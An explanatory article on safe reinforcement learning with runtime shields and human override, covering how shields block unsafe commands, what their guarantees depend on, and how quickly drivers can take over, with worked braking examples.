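# Safe reinforcement learning with runtime shields and human override: how they interact and what risk remains

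## What are a runtime shield and a human override, and why use both?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error while keeping within fixed safety limits. Much of the work concerns physical machines such as cars, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms. Engineers can add two safeguards to a machine run by a learned controller. A runtime shield is software that checks each command the controller proposes and blocks or changes an unsafe one before it takes effect. A human override is any act by which a person replaces, vetoes or releases what the automatic system would do, from pressing a stop button to seizing the steering wheel. Both safeguards act on the same machine, often within the same second, so how well each works depends partly on the other.

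### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning the learned controller goes by the name of agent. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of the present situation (for a car: its speed, its position, the gap to whatever is ahead), and chooses an action, such as how hard to brake. The world outside the agent, its environment, then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes as

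G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count. Much of the difficulty comes from delay, because the crash happens several steps after the steering mistake.

Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Bista compares it to a child on a bicycle, who tries things, falls off and adjusts. To find better actions, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. One simple method is to take the best-known action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.01 and a car's software acts ten times a second, the car does something random every ten seconds on average. A bad guess in a computer game only forces a restart, but it may destroy real hardware. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish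 and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot's torque limit, where a single breach can do irreversible damage. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, points out that even an agent that has stopped exploring and takes only its best-known actions can still take an unsafe one.

Subtracting reward for every crash helps, but a faster or shorter route can still earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to cross a simulated grid with lava tiles. The agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an unshielded drone flying in simulated wind was penalised for collisions during training. It still settled on the shortest and narrowest route to its target, which carried a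 relatively high risk of hitting a building.

A formal limit on average harm can also permit rare accidents. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish limits on a policy's expected total cost from limits that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. A driving policy that crashes once in ten thousand trips could well satisfy a limit on expected cost while breaking the distance rule. Designers often enforce every-step limits with a mechanism outside the policy, such as a shield.

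### The shield and its fallback

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the arrangement using two signals. The primary controller (here, the agent) issues a desired input, u_des. The shield takes u_des and the state, and issues the actual input, u_act, which the machine receives. The shield's first objective is to keep the machine within its safety constraints. Subject to that, it keeps u_act as close to u_des as possible, and most of the time the two are identical. Engineers have invented this idea several times, under names including run time assurance, safety filtering, sandboxing and emergency braking.

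The check needs only the state and the proposed command, so it does not depend on how the policy works inside. Engineers can verify the shield once and keep it while they retrain the policy or swap in a larger neural network. This is a considerable advantage because nobody can yet verify a large network in the way that aviation authorities expect of flight software. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that the module is meant to increase confidence in a system, and that engineers should have some confidence in the primary controller without it.

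A shield has to account for later states because an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the basic difficulty of safety-critical control. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken the rule "do not hit the wall", but no braking can prevent the crash. The shield must therefore keep the machine inside its safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions can still avoid every forbidden state. Shields differ in how they work out that set and in what they do near its edge.

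When a shield rejects a proposed action, it substitutes a fallback, such as braking to a stop. The fallback can be a single action or a whole backup controller. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, treats a drastic fallback as deliberately abandoning the task to reach a safe end state. A road vehicle or a small drone can come to a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers may have it circle in a safe area.

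The fallback deserves as much attention as the check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports one experiment in which the shield intervened at every step. Safety was perfect, but the learned policy contributed nothing because the backup controller was in effect running the machine. The paper concludes that practical performance depends critically on the quality of the backup and the size of the region in which it has proven safe.

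### The person's part

A person can override the machine by stopping it, correcting a single command, or taking continuous control, which is called a takeover. They can also lift a restriction imposed by the automatic system, for instance by switching off the shield. This last kind of override is easy to forget because the word "override" suggests preventing harm, and lifting a restriction can prevent harm or cause it.

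The international specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) defines a control point as any part of a system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch. Engagement of control means taking over a set of control points, disengagement means releasing them, and a transfer of control consists of both. (The "controller" here is the person or other outside agent, which is the reverse of how control engineers use the word.) To be controllable, a system must represent its state to the person well enough for them to control it, and it must accept and execute their instructions. A stop button is therefore not enough if the person can't see what the machine is doing.

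### One control cycle on the road

In a simplified example, a learned driving policy is steering a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards another car that has stopped in its lane. A shield checks the policy's commands, and a supervising driver sits behind the wheel. The software runs ten cycles a second, so the car travels 2 metres per cycle. Full braking takes effect at once and decelerates the car at 8 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 20²/16 = 25 metres to stop.

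Suppose the gap is 60 metres and the policy proposes to hold the car's speed. The shield calculates that after one more cycle the gap would be 58 metres and full braking would still stop the car in 25 metres, so it allows the command. Unless the driver intervenes, the command goes to the actuators, the motors and brakes that carry it out. The car moves, the sensors measure the new state, and the cycle repeats.

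If the policy keeps proposing the same action, the shield keeps allowing it until the gap is down to 26 metres. Another cycle at full speed would leave 24 metres, and the car needs 25 to stop, so the shield rejects the proposal and substitutes its fallback, full braking. The car stops about a metre short. A real shield would also add a buffer for wet roads, brake lag and sensor error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) defines the learning problem so that the next state depends on the action after the shield has modified it, whatever the policy first proposed.

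The driver can step in at any cycle by braking, steering into the next lane, or pressing the accelerator against the shield's braking. The authority order, the rule that ranks agent, shield and human when their commands differ, then determines which command reaches the actuators. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to press the brake pedal after noticing the stopped car, their own car travels 30 metres before it begins to slow. A driver who means to stop by braking must therefore notice the stopped car from at least 55 metres away. If the driver first notices it between 55 and 26 metres away, only the shield can still stop the car in time.

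### Why designers combine them

Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident that shows why a shield's speed matters and why a human supervisor needs a way to intervene. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw it happen and radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS shields a human pilot rather than a learned policy, but the mechanism is the one described above. The instructor had recognised the danger in time but had no control point for the student's aircraft, and could only give instructions by radio.

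A shield is fast, but it relies on a model of the world and a list of rules. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not prevent the machine from reaching it. It can guarantee that the machine never enters a state marked "collision", to use the example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but it cannot guarantee that a vision system has classified an object correctly. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes Perception Simplex, an earlier shield for self-driving cars that is well verified but narrow. It uses laser ranging to detect whether an obstacle exists and takes no account of what the obstacle is. Its guarantee covers only obstacles above a minimum height, which increases with distance, and its only response is to bring the car to a full stop.

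On the example road, that full stop might be wrong because a lorry may be ten metres behind, or a police officer beside the stopped car may be waving traffic into the next lane. The shield has no rule for either situation, but an attentive driver would quickly notice both.

The designers of Auto GCAS handled such gaps in two ways. They specified the exceptions they could foresee, so the system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. For the rest, they relied on the pilot, who must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or turn the system off. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a similar, more recent design for automated vehicles. One monitor checks the vehicle's behaviour against requirements, and another checks for scenes unlike those encountered in development and testing. In more severe situations, a remote operator can drive the vehicle over the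 network or send someone to its location.

### What two safeguards leave over

The usual measure of success for a shield and an override is residual risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines it as "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guide's examples of these measures include protective devices and supervision, which cover both a shield and a watchful driver. It ranks inherently safe design first, above guards and protective devices, because experience shows that even well-designed guards can fail or be bypassed. It ranks information for users last because people may not follow it. A learned policy that nobody can verify offers little inherently safe design, so its designers have to rely on the lower-ranked measures.

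Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary, distinguishes the residual risk left after the designer's measures from that left after the user's. The shield is a designer's measure. A manufacturer that counts on the driver's attention is relying on a measure that is largely the user's and that the manufacturer does not control.

Two safeguards should leave much less risk than one if they fail independently. If each misses one hazard in a hundred, only one in ten thousand would then get past both. As Bansal and colleagues note, redundant computers remain vulnerable to correlated faults and shared design errors, which is why engineers prefer backups that use different algorithms or sensors. A person differs from a laser-ranging algorithm about as much as a backup can, but fog can prevent both the laser and the driver from detecting a hazard. This is called a common-cause failure, because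 a single cause disables both safeguards.

The safeguards can also work against each other. ISO/IEC warn drafters to make sure that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable one, and Auto GCAS risked doing so. During its development, one pilot said that a single false fly-up, an automatic pull-up with no ground to avoid, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Because of such fears, its designers ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements. Similarly, a driver has good reason to disable a shield that brakes hard for shadows and overhead signs. With the shield off, a driver who notices the stopped car at 40 metres would brake too late to avoid it.

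## How does a shield decide what to block, and what does it guarantee?

The designers of a shield have to settle which actions it lets through and what it does about the rest. For the car approaching a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s, the check only has to add the distance covered in one cycle to the braking distance. The smallest gap at which the shield can allow another cycle at full speed is

v²/2a + vΔt = 25 + 2 = 27 metres,

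where v is the speed, a is the deceleration under full braking and Δt is the length of a cycle. The shield must therefore act by 27 metres, which is 1.35 seconds before impact at constant speed. (In the earlier example the checks fell at 28 and 26 metres, so the brakes came on at 26.) The limit grows quickly with speed, and at 30 m/s it is already 59 metres.

### Before or after the agent chooses

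A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both arrangements. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and corrects the choice if it is unsafe.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) further divides the methods into masking, replacement and projection. Suppose the gap is 26 metres and the agent can hold its speed, brake gently at 4 m/s² or brake fully at 8 m/s². Holding speed fails the check. One cycle of gentle braking just passes, because it leaves 24.02 metres of road and the car then needs 24.01 metres to stop.

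The pre-shield uses masking, which removes "hold speed" before the agent chooses. If the policy would have held speed with probability 0.8, braked gently with 0.15 and braked fully with 0.05, masking rescales the two braking probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

Replacement and projection both act after the agent has chosen an action. With replacement, the shield replaces "hold speed" with an action that need not resemble it. This is usually a fixed failsafe action, here full braking, although some designs pick a safe action at random. With projection, the shield issues the safe action closest to the proposal. If the brakes can apply any deceleration from 0 to 8 m/s², the safe value closest to no braking is just under 4 m/s². This leaves the car almost no safety margin, and it will need nearly full braking in the next cycle.

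Masking works only if the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions and the check is fast enough to test many actions per cycle. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for brake pressure but not for a choice between "turn left" and "wait". Replacement with a fixed failsafe takes the least computation, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when a complex situation leaves no time to compute all the safe actions.

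A post-shield also works with a policy that has finished training, and the agent doesn't need to know about the shield. It suits human commands for the same reason. A driver can't follow a list of permitted pedal positions that changes ten times a second, so a shield that also covers the driver has to correct commands after the driver gives them.

Whichever method the designers choose, the check must never pass an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. Such a rejection is called a false intervention, and a cautious check will produce some.

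### Deriving a shield from a rule

A formula is enough for braking distance, but for rules about sequences of events, Alshiekh and colleagues use software to compute the shield. In their example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank while trying to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

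The engineers begin by writing the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. G means "always", so the rule against overflowing becomes G(level < 100). Under the rule about wear, whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The formula for this rule also uses X, which means "at the next step". Software translates the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows that tracks whether events so far have obeyed the rules.

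The engineers also supply a model of the tank. The model can be crude. In it, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. It omits the heater because the rule doesn't depend on it. This kind of model is called an abstraction. It must include everything the real tank can do, but it may also include behaviour the real tank never shows.

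The software then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game, in this case with 602 states. One player sets the valve. The other, the environment, picks the flows within the stated limits and tries to bring about a violation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how to solve such a game by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state from which the environment can force play into a marked state, whatever the first player does.
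3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The unmarked states form the winning region, or safe set. In the article's example of a drone flying in wind, the method marks a cell beside a building because the wind could blow the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east.

The finished shield allows an action only if it leads to the winning region however the environment responds. For the tank, the shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, and from 94 it could reach 100. The 93-litre limit follows from the rule and the model, and no engineer entered it by hand.

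Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct, meaning that the rule holds whatever the agent proposes. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. Both proofs assume that the real tank behaves as the abstraction allows. If it ever doesn't, the game counts as won from then on, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds.

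The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the game grows rapidly with each detail added to the model. Designers therefore leave out details that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

### Comparing risk with a threshold

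Treating the environment as an opponent can leave the agent with very little to do. A delivery drone can't rule out that another aircraft will behave wildly, so a shield that demands absolute safety might never let it take off. Probabilistic shields use the odds instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_min(s′, h − 1).

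The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The last term is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps. The risk of an action is therefore the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

A pre-shield then lists every action whose risk is at most a threshold δ. The sample code in the paper sets δ to 0.05 and looks 15 steps ahead. If no action passes, the shield offers the least risky ones so that the agent can still act, even though their risk exceeds δ.

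A probabilistic shield checks only a limited number of steps ahead. Over an unlimited future, an event with a small chance at every step will almost certainly happen, so the shield would be nearly as strict as an absolute one. Designers might set the limit to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

The threshold can change behaviour considerably. In the windy-drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the drone kept its short route between the buildings at thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, with slightly more clearance, but at a threshold of zero it flew all the way round them.

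### Measuring the margin that remains

Cars, aircraft and robot arms move through a continuous range of positions and speeds, which a finite game can only approximate. Control engineers often use a safety value function instead. It assigns each state x a number V(x), the smallest safety margin that the machine will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, write it as

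V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Here g(x) is the current margin, which is negative in a forbidden state, and f(x, u) is the state that follows if the machine takes action u. The "max" picks the action with the best future. The "min" is there because a good future can't make up for a small margin now. V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer has to find a function that satisfies it for all states together. The safe set consists of all states where V(x) is zero or more.

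For the car, g is the gap and V is the gap minus the braking distance. V is how far the car can travel at its current speed before the driver or the policy must brake fully to stop within the gap. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, V is 35 metres. After one cycle of full braking, the gap is 58.04 metres and the braking distance is 23.04 metres, so V is still 35. After one cycle at constant speed instead, V is 33.

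The simplest way to use V is to leave the agent alone while V is above zero and switch to the fallback when V reaches zero. Oh and colleagues call this a last-resort filter. (The car's shield acts only once per cycle, so it has to look one cycle ahead, which accounts for the extra 2 metres.) The filter gives the agent as much freedom as safety permits, but its corrections are abrupt. Passengers go from no braking to full braking within a tenth of a second.

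A control barrier function makes the correction earlier and smaller by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. In the version that Oh and colleagues use, the shield picks the action u closest to the proposed command that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x).

Q(x, u) is the smallest margin from now on if the machine takes action u first and then acts as safely as possible. The designer sets γ between 0 and 1. This γ is unrelated to the one that discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.9, the machine may use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each cycle.

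Holding speed reduces the car's margin by 2 metres per cycle, so this rule permits it only when V is at least 20, which means a gap of at least 45 metres. At 44 metres, V is 19 and the rule allows a reduction of only 1.9 metres, so the shield adds braking of about 0.4 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice. If the policy keeps proposing to hold speed, the braking builds up over roughly three seconds and peaks below 7 m/s². *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) likewise finds that limiting the rate of decrease removes sudden switching from the commands.

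The rule keeps the machine safe because γV(x) can't be negative while V(x) is zero or more, so the next state always has a margin of at least zero. The shield also always has an action it can allow, because the safest action preserves the whole margin and so satisfies the rule.

However, the barrier function's gentler braking starts earlier, so it can intervene when there is no danger. If a driver means to change lanes at 35 metres, the barrier function still brakes at 44 metres, whereas a last-resort filter would not intervene. A lower γ delays the first correction and makes it harsher. At γ = 0, the rule allows any action that keeps the next state inside the safe set.

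V is easy to calculate for one car on a straight road, but the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Oh and colleagues put the limit of the standard numerical methods at about six variables. Their racing simulator describes each situation with 133 numbers, so they trained a neural network for more than three weeks to approximate Q. The guarantee then holds only if the approximation is valid, which they did not set out to prove. Alternatively, an engineer can write a barrier function by hand. These functions generally protect a smaller set of states than V does, and they are hard to find when obstacles move.

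### Using the fallback as the test

Many shields avoid computing V by simulating their own fallback, as the car's shield does. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three such methods. The simplest, Model Predictive Shielding, predicts the path the machine would take if it applied the proposed control for one more cycle and then switched to the fallback. It allows the proposed control if this path avoids forbidden states and ends in a state from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. Otherwise it switches to the fallback immediately.

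One fallback is enough to prove an action safe, but the shield then counts a state as safe only if that fallback works from there. The car's shield brakes at 26 metres even if the next lane is empty and the car could easily swerve around the obstacle. A better fallback lets the shield allow more actions.

Kim and colleagues point out another source of false interventions. Model Predictive Shielding checks whether the fallback would work after one more cycle, but the agent's own plan may be safe without it. In one of their simulations, a car drives along a clear lane. Its fallback is to move to an empty lane further over, but another vehicle is in the lane between. The shield makes the car change lanes, although it could have safely driven on.

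A method called gatekeeper avoids this by searching for the longest time the agcan stay in control and still switch successfully to the fallback. In the lane simulation, gatekeeper left the agent in control 100 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for Model Predictive Shielding and 60.8 per cent for the third method, which uses the fallback to build a barrier function.

In a second simulation, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept past. The only place to avoid it was a pocket in the side wall. All three methods kept the robot safe, but only gatekeeper got it to its goal, after sending it into the pocket once. The other two kept sending it back to the pocket. Each result is an average over only five trials, though, and gatekeeper had to predict the agent's behaviour up to ten seconds ahead. If it can search only a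 short way ahead, it does little better than Model Predictive Shielding.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Hobbs and colleagues express the guarantee as invariance: a machine that starts in the safe set stays there for all time. This is a strong claim, because it holds for every possible agent, including an untrained or malicious one. It is also a conditional claim. The machine avoids every forbidden state if all of the following are true:

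- The rule covers the harm that matters. "Do not hit the car ahead" does not protect anyone from the lorry behind. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the rule to "legal" or "passive" safety, which excludes unavoidable collisions that others cause.
- The model includes everything that the machine and its surroundings can do. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop instead of 25.
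- The estimate of the state is accurate enough. If a sensor reads 2 metres too many, the shield can allow one cycle too many, and the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.
- The check finishes and the command takes effect in time. A brake lag of 0.3 seconds adds 6 metres.
- The fallback works as the designers assumed, in the state where the shield calls on it.
- The machine starts inside the safe set. If a driver hands back control 20 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, braking can no longer prevent the crash.

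Designers can relax the conditions on the model and the sensors by building uncertainty into the calculation. Hobbs and colleagues describe models that give a range of possible behaviour, so that the shield can prepare for the worst case. If the car's brakes might deliver anything from 5 to 8 m/s², the shield has to act by 42 metres, which is 15 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road. With a wider range, the guarantee holds under more conditions, but the shield also makes more false interventions.

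### What "safe with probability 1 − δ" means

A probabilistic shield's guarantee also depends on what the probability refers to, because a threshold on each action's risk does not limit the risk of a whole run to the same figure. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent that takes four steps and at each step can choose a safe action or a gamble with a 0.1 chance of disaster. The rule allows a total risk of 0.1, and the shield permits the gamble at every step because gambling once and then playing safe would satisfy the rule. An agent that gambles all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ chance of disaster, or about 34 per cent, even though the shield approved every action.

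Small risks per action add up quickly for a machine that acts ten times a second. If each action carries an independent 0.001 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a ten-minute drive of 6,000 actions is above 99 per cent. To keep the risk for the whole drive below 1 per cent, the risk per action would have to be less than two in a million. Hobbs and colleagues cite a much stricter standard from commercial aviation, where a failure counts as extremely improbable at about one in a billion flight hours. At ten actions a second, that standard limits the risk per action to about 3 in 100 trillion.

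Designers would like a shield that limits the risk of the whole run and never interferes with an agent that already respects the limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always do both when the permitted risk is above zero and below one. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and probabilities in reinforcement learning.)

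The proof uses a small example. A fair coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, and each room offers a safe action and a fatal one. The permitted risk of death is 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is not. When an agent reaches room 1 and proposes the fatal action, the shield can't determine what it would have done in room 2. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the agent that would have acted safely in room 2 and so was within the limit. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, the agent that would choose it in both is certain to die.

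A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths that the agent did not take. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as careful as possible on them. It never blocks an agent that is within the risk limit, but it can let the total risk exceed that limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those paths and keeps the total risk within the limit. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

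Heck and colleagues propose a compromise that they call a saturated shield. It keeps the total risk within the limit but would become unsafe if it permitted any further policy. In the coin-toss example, it might permit the fatal action in room 1 and always block it in room 2. They approach such a shield gradually, starting with a strict one and adding permissions from recorded runs as long as the total risk stays within the limit.

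One of their tests simulated a power-management task in which an agent serves as many requests as it can before a battery runs out. The permitted risk was 0.01, and without a shield a greedy agent had a risk of 0.479. A shield with a per-action threshold allowed everything the agent did, which left the risk unchanged. A shield that allowed no avoidable risk cut the risk to zero and let through 77.1 per cent of the agent's actions. The step-by-step shield, built while the agent ran, reduced the risk to 0.010 and let through 79.0 per cent.

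The gain is small there, but on a large drone-delivery task with a risk limit of 0.2, the share of permitted actions rose from 16.0 to 73.3 per cent. The per-action shield permitted even more, 91.5 per cent, and kept the risk at 0.139, though nothing in its design ensured that it would stay within the limit. All these probabilities come from a model that is fully available to the shield, so the guarantee holds only if the model's probabilities are correct.

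Some shields guarantee safety only on average. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget for the run, and the shield mixes in the safest known action whenever the agent's plans would exceed the budget in expectation. In the paper's introductory example, the budget is 0.5 and the best permitted policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Its average cost is exactly 0.5, but a run that takes the higher-cost action exceeds the budget. The method learns to estimate costs from experience, without needing a model of the environment, and its limit on the average cost is only as tight as those estimates are accurate.

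## How well can people take over, and how does a shield change that?

If a condition behind a shield's guarantee fails, the person supervising the machine may be the only protection left. Whether they can help depends on how much time they have, what they know about the situation, and which kind of override they use.

### Four forms of override

To veto an action, a person has to know what the machine is about to do and what would follow, and respond before the action starts. People are too slow to do this for individual driving commands. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. They took 0.87 seconds on average, and software running ten cycles a second would have issued eight more commands by then. A veto can work for slower decisions, such as a lane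 change that the car announces several seconds ahead.

Taking continuous control requires much more information. The driver needs to know the car's speed, where the danger is and what the surrounding traffic is doing. Zhang and colleagues break the process, which usually takes seconds, into stages: perceiving the signal or the danger, making sense of it, choosing a response, getting hands and feet back to the controls, and acting.

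A person can also respond to a machine's request for help, often from a remote office. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual steps, based on interviews with experts. The vehicle detects a problem and alerts a remote operator while carrying out its fallback. The operator connects, assesses the scene, and then either drives the vehicle or gives it guidance, such as permission to cross a solid line. The vehicle is probably standing still by then, so the operator has time to think. But the operator needs to understand the scene, and the vehicle has to interpret the response unambiguously. These requests can be frequent. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) reports that the robotaxi company Cruise confirmed its cars relied on human help about every four to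 five miles.

Pressing stop requires the least information because the person only has to notice that something is wrong. On the example road, a driver who responds in 0.87 seconds can stop in time from about 42 metres. But a stop button helps only people who can reach it. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes incidents with driverless cars in which first responders had to get help from remote staff or disable the self-driving system by hand.

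### How long a takeover takes

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Almost all used driving simulators, and five used a real car. Each experiment measured the time from a takeover request or a critical event until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 group averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The longest times come partly from people who had no reason to hurry. In the experiment with the 19.79-second average, participants saw a 60-second countdown. Groups that faced an immediate risk of collision, or were told to react as fast as possible, averaged 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds for groups under little pressure. So 2.5 seconds is a reasonable average for an urgent takeover, but many drivers will be slower. The spread of times within a group rose steeply with its average (correlation 0.82),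 so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to produce some very slow ones.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The last column below converts their results into distance for the example car.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the danger | +1.35 s | +27 m |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +27 m |
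| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s | +24 m |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s | +6 m |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | −12 m |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | −20 m |
| Request by sound, compared with a visual request only (few studies) | −1.41 s | −28 m |

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, cites reports from four car manufacturers covering 1,143 takeovers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on the UK government's website, gives 3 to 20 seconds as the time drivers need to regain enough awareness of the road. These figures are compatible because a driver can press the brake well before understanding what is happening.

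### How well people drive once they have control

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people in a driving simulator at 100 km/h. A warning sounded 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead, while they were doing a memory task. Each person did this nine times and avoided the crash every time. In denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. Harder versions of the memory task also brought them closer to a collision but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

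Drivers performed best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after responding, a margin that Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer. However, the warning always came 7 seconds ahead, so only drivers who responded quickly had a long buffer. The result therefore doesn't show that slow drivers would also do better with more time, though they probably would.

On real roads, when a driver takes over while closing on the vehicle ahead, the safety margin usually shrinks before it recovers. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers from partial automation, which controls speed and steering while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured the safety margin as time to collision, the gap divided by the closing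 speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The conflict took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve.

Time to collision can fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to stop in time. If the driver in the running example brakes steadily at 4 m/s² from 75 metres, the car stops with 25 metres to spare, but its time to collision falls from 3.75 to about 3.5 seconds before it starts to rise. Wang and Zhou's figures also can't show what would have happened if the drivers had left the automation on.

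The type of hazard also affects how people take over. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had simulator drivers take over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene, with no other task, during a conversation, or during a memory task. The drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians than for crash scenes. The extra tasks affected vehicle control less than the type of hazard did. A takeover time measured with one type of hazard may therefore be a poor guide to another.

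### Driving over a network

Remote driving delays both the driver's view of the road and the commands sent to the car. Small delays may do little harm. Musicant and colleagues had 29 students drive a simulated city route with delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. Steering and braking were slightly sharper at 150 milliseconds, so a larger study might have detected an effect.

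Results for longer delays are less consistent. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) had 25 people drive a simulated car in situations such as construction sites and pedestrians getting off a bus. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay and also varied the video quality. Longer delays raised workload but affected driving only modestly. However, the system already had a delay of 413 milliseconds, so even the baseline was fairly slow. In an older simulation by Brudnak, which Musicant and colleagues summarise, a delay of 500 milliseconds cut speed by 30 per cent and increased deviation from the intended path by 148 per cent.

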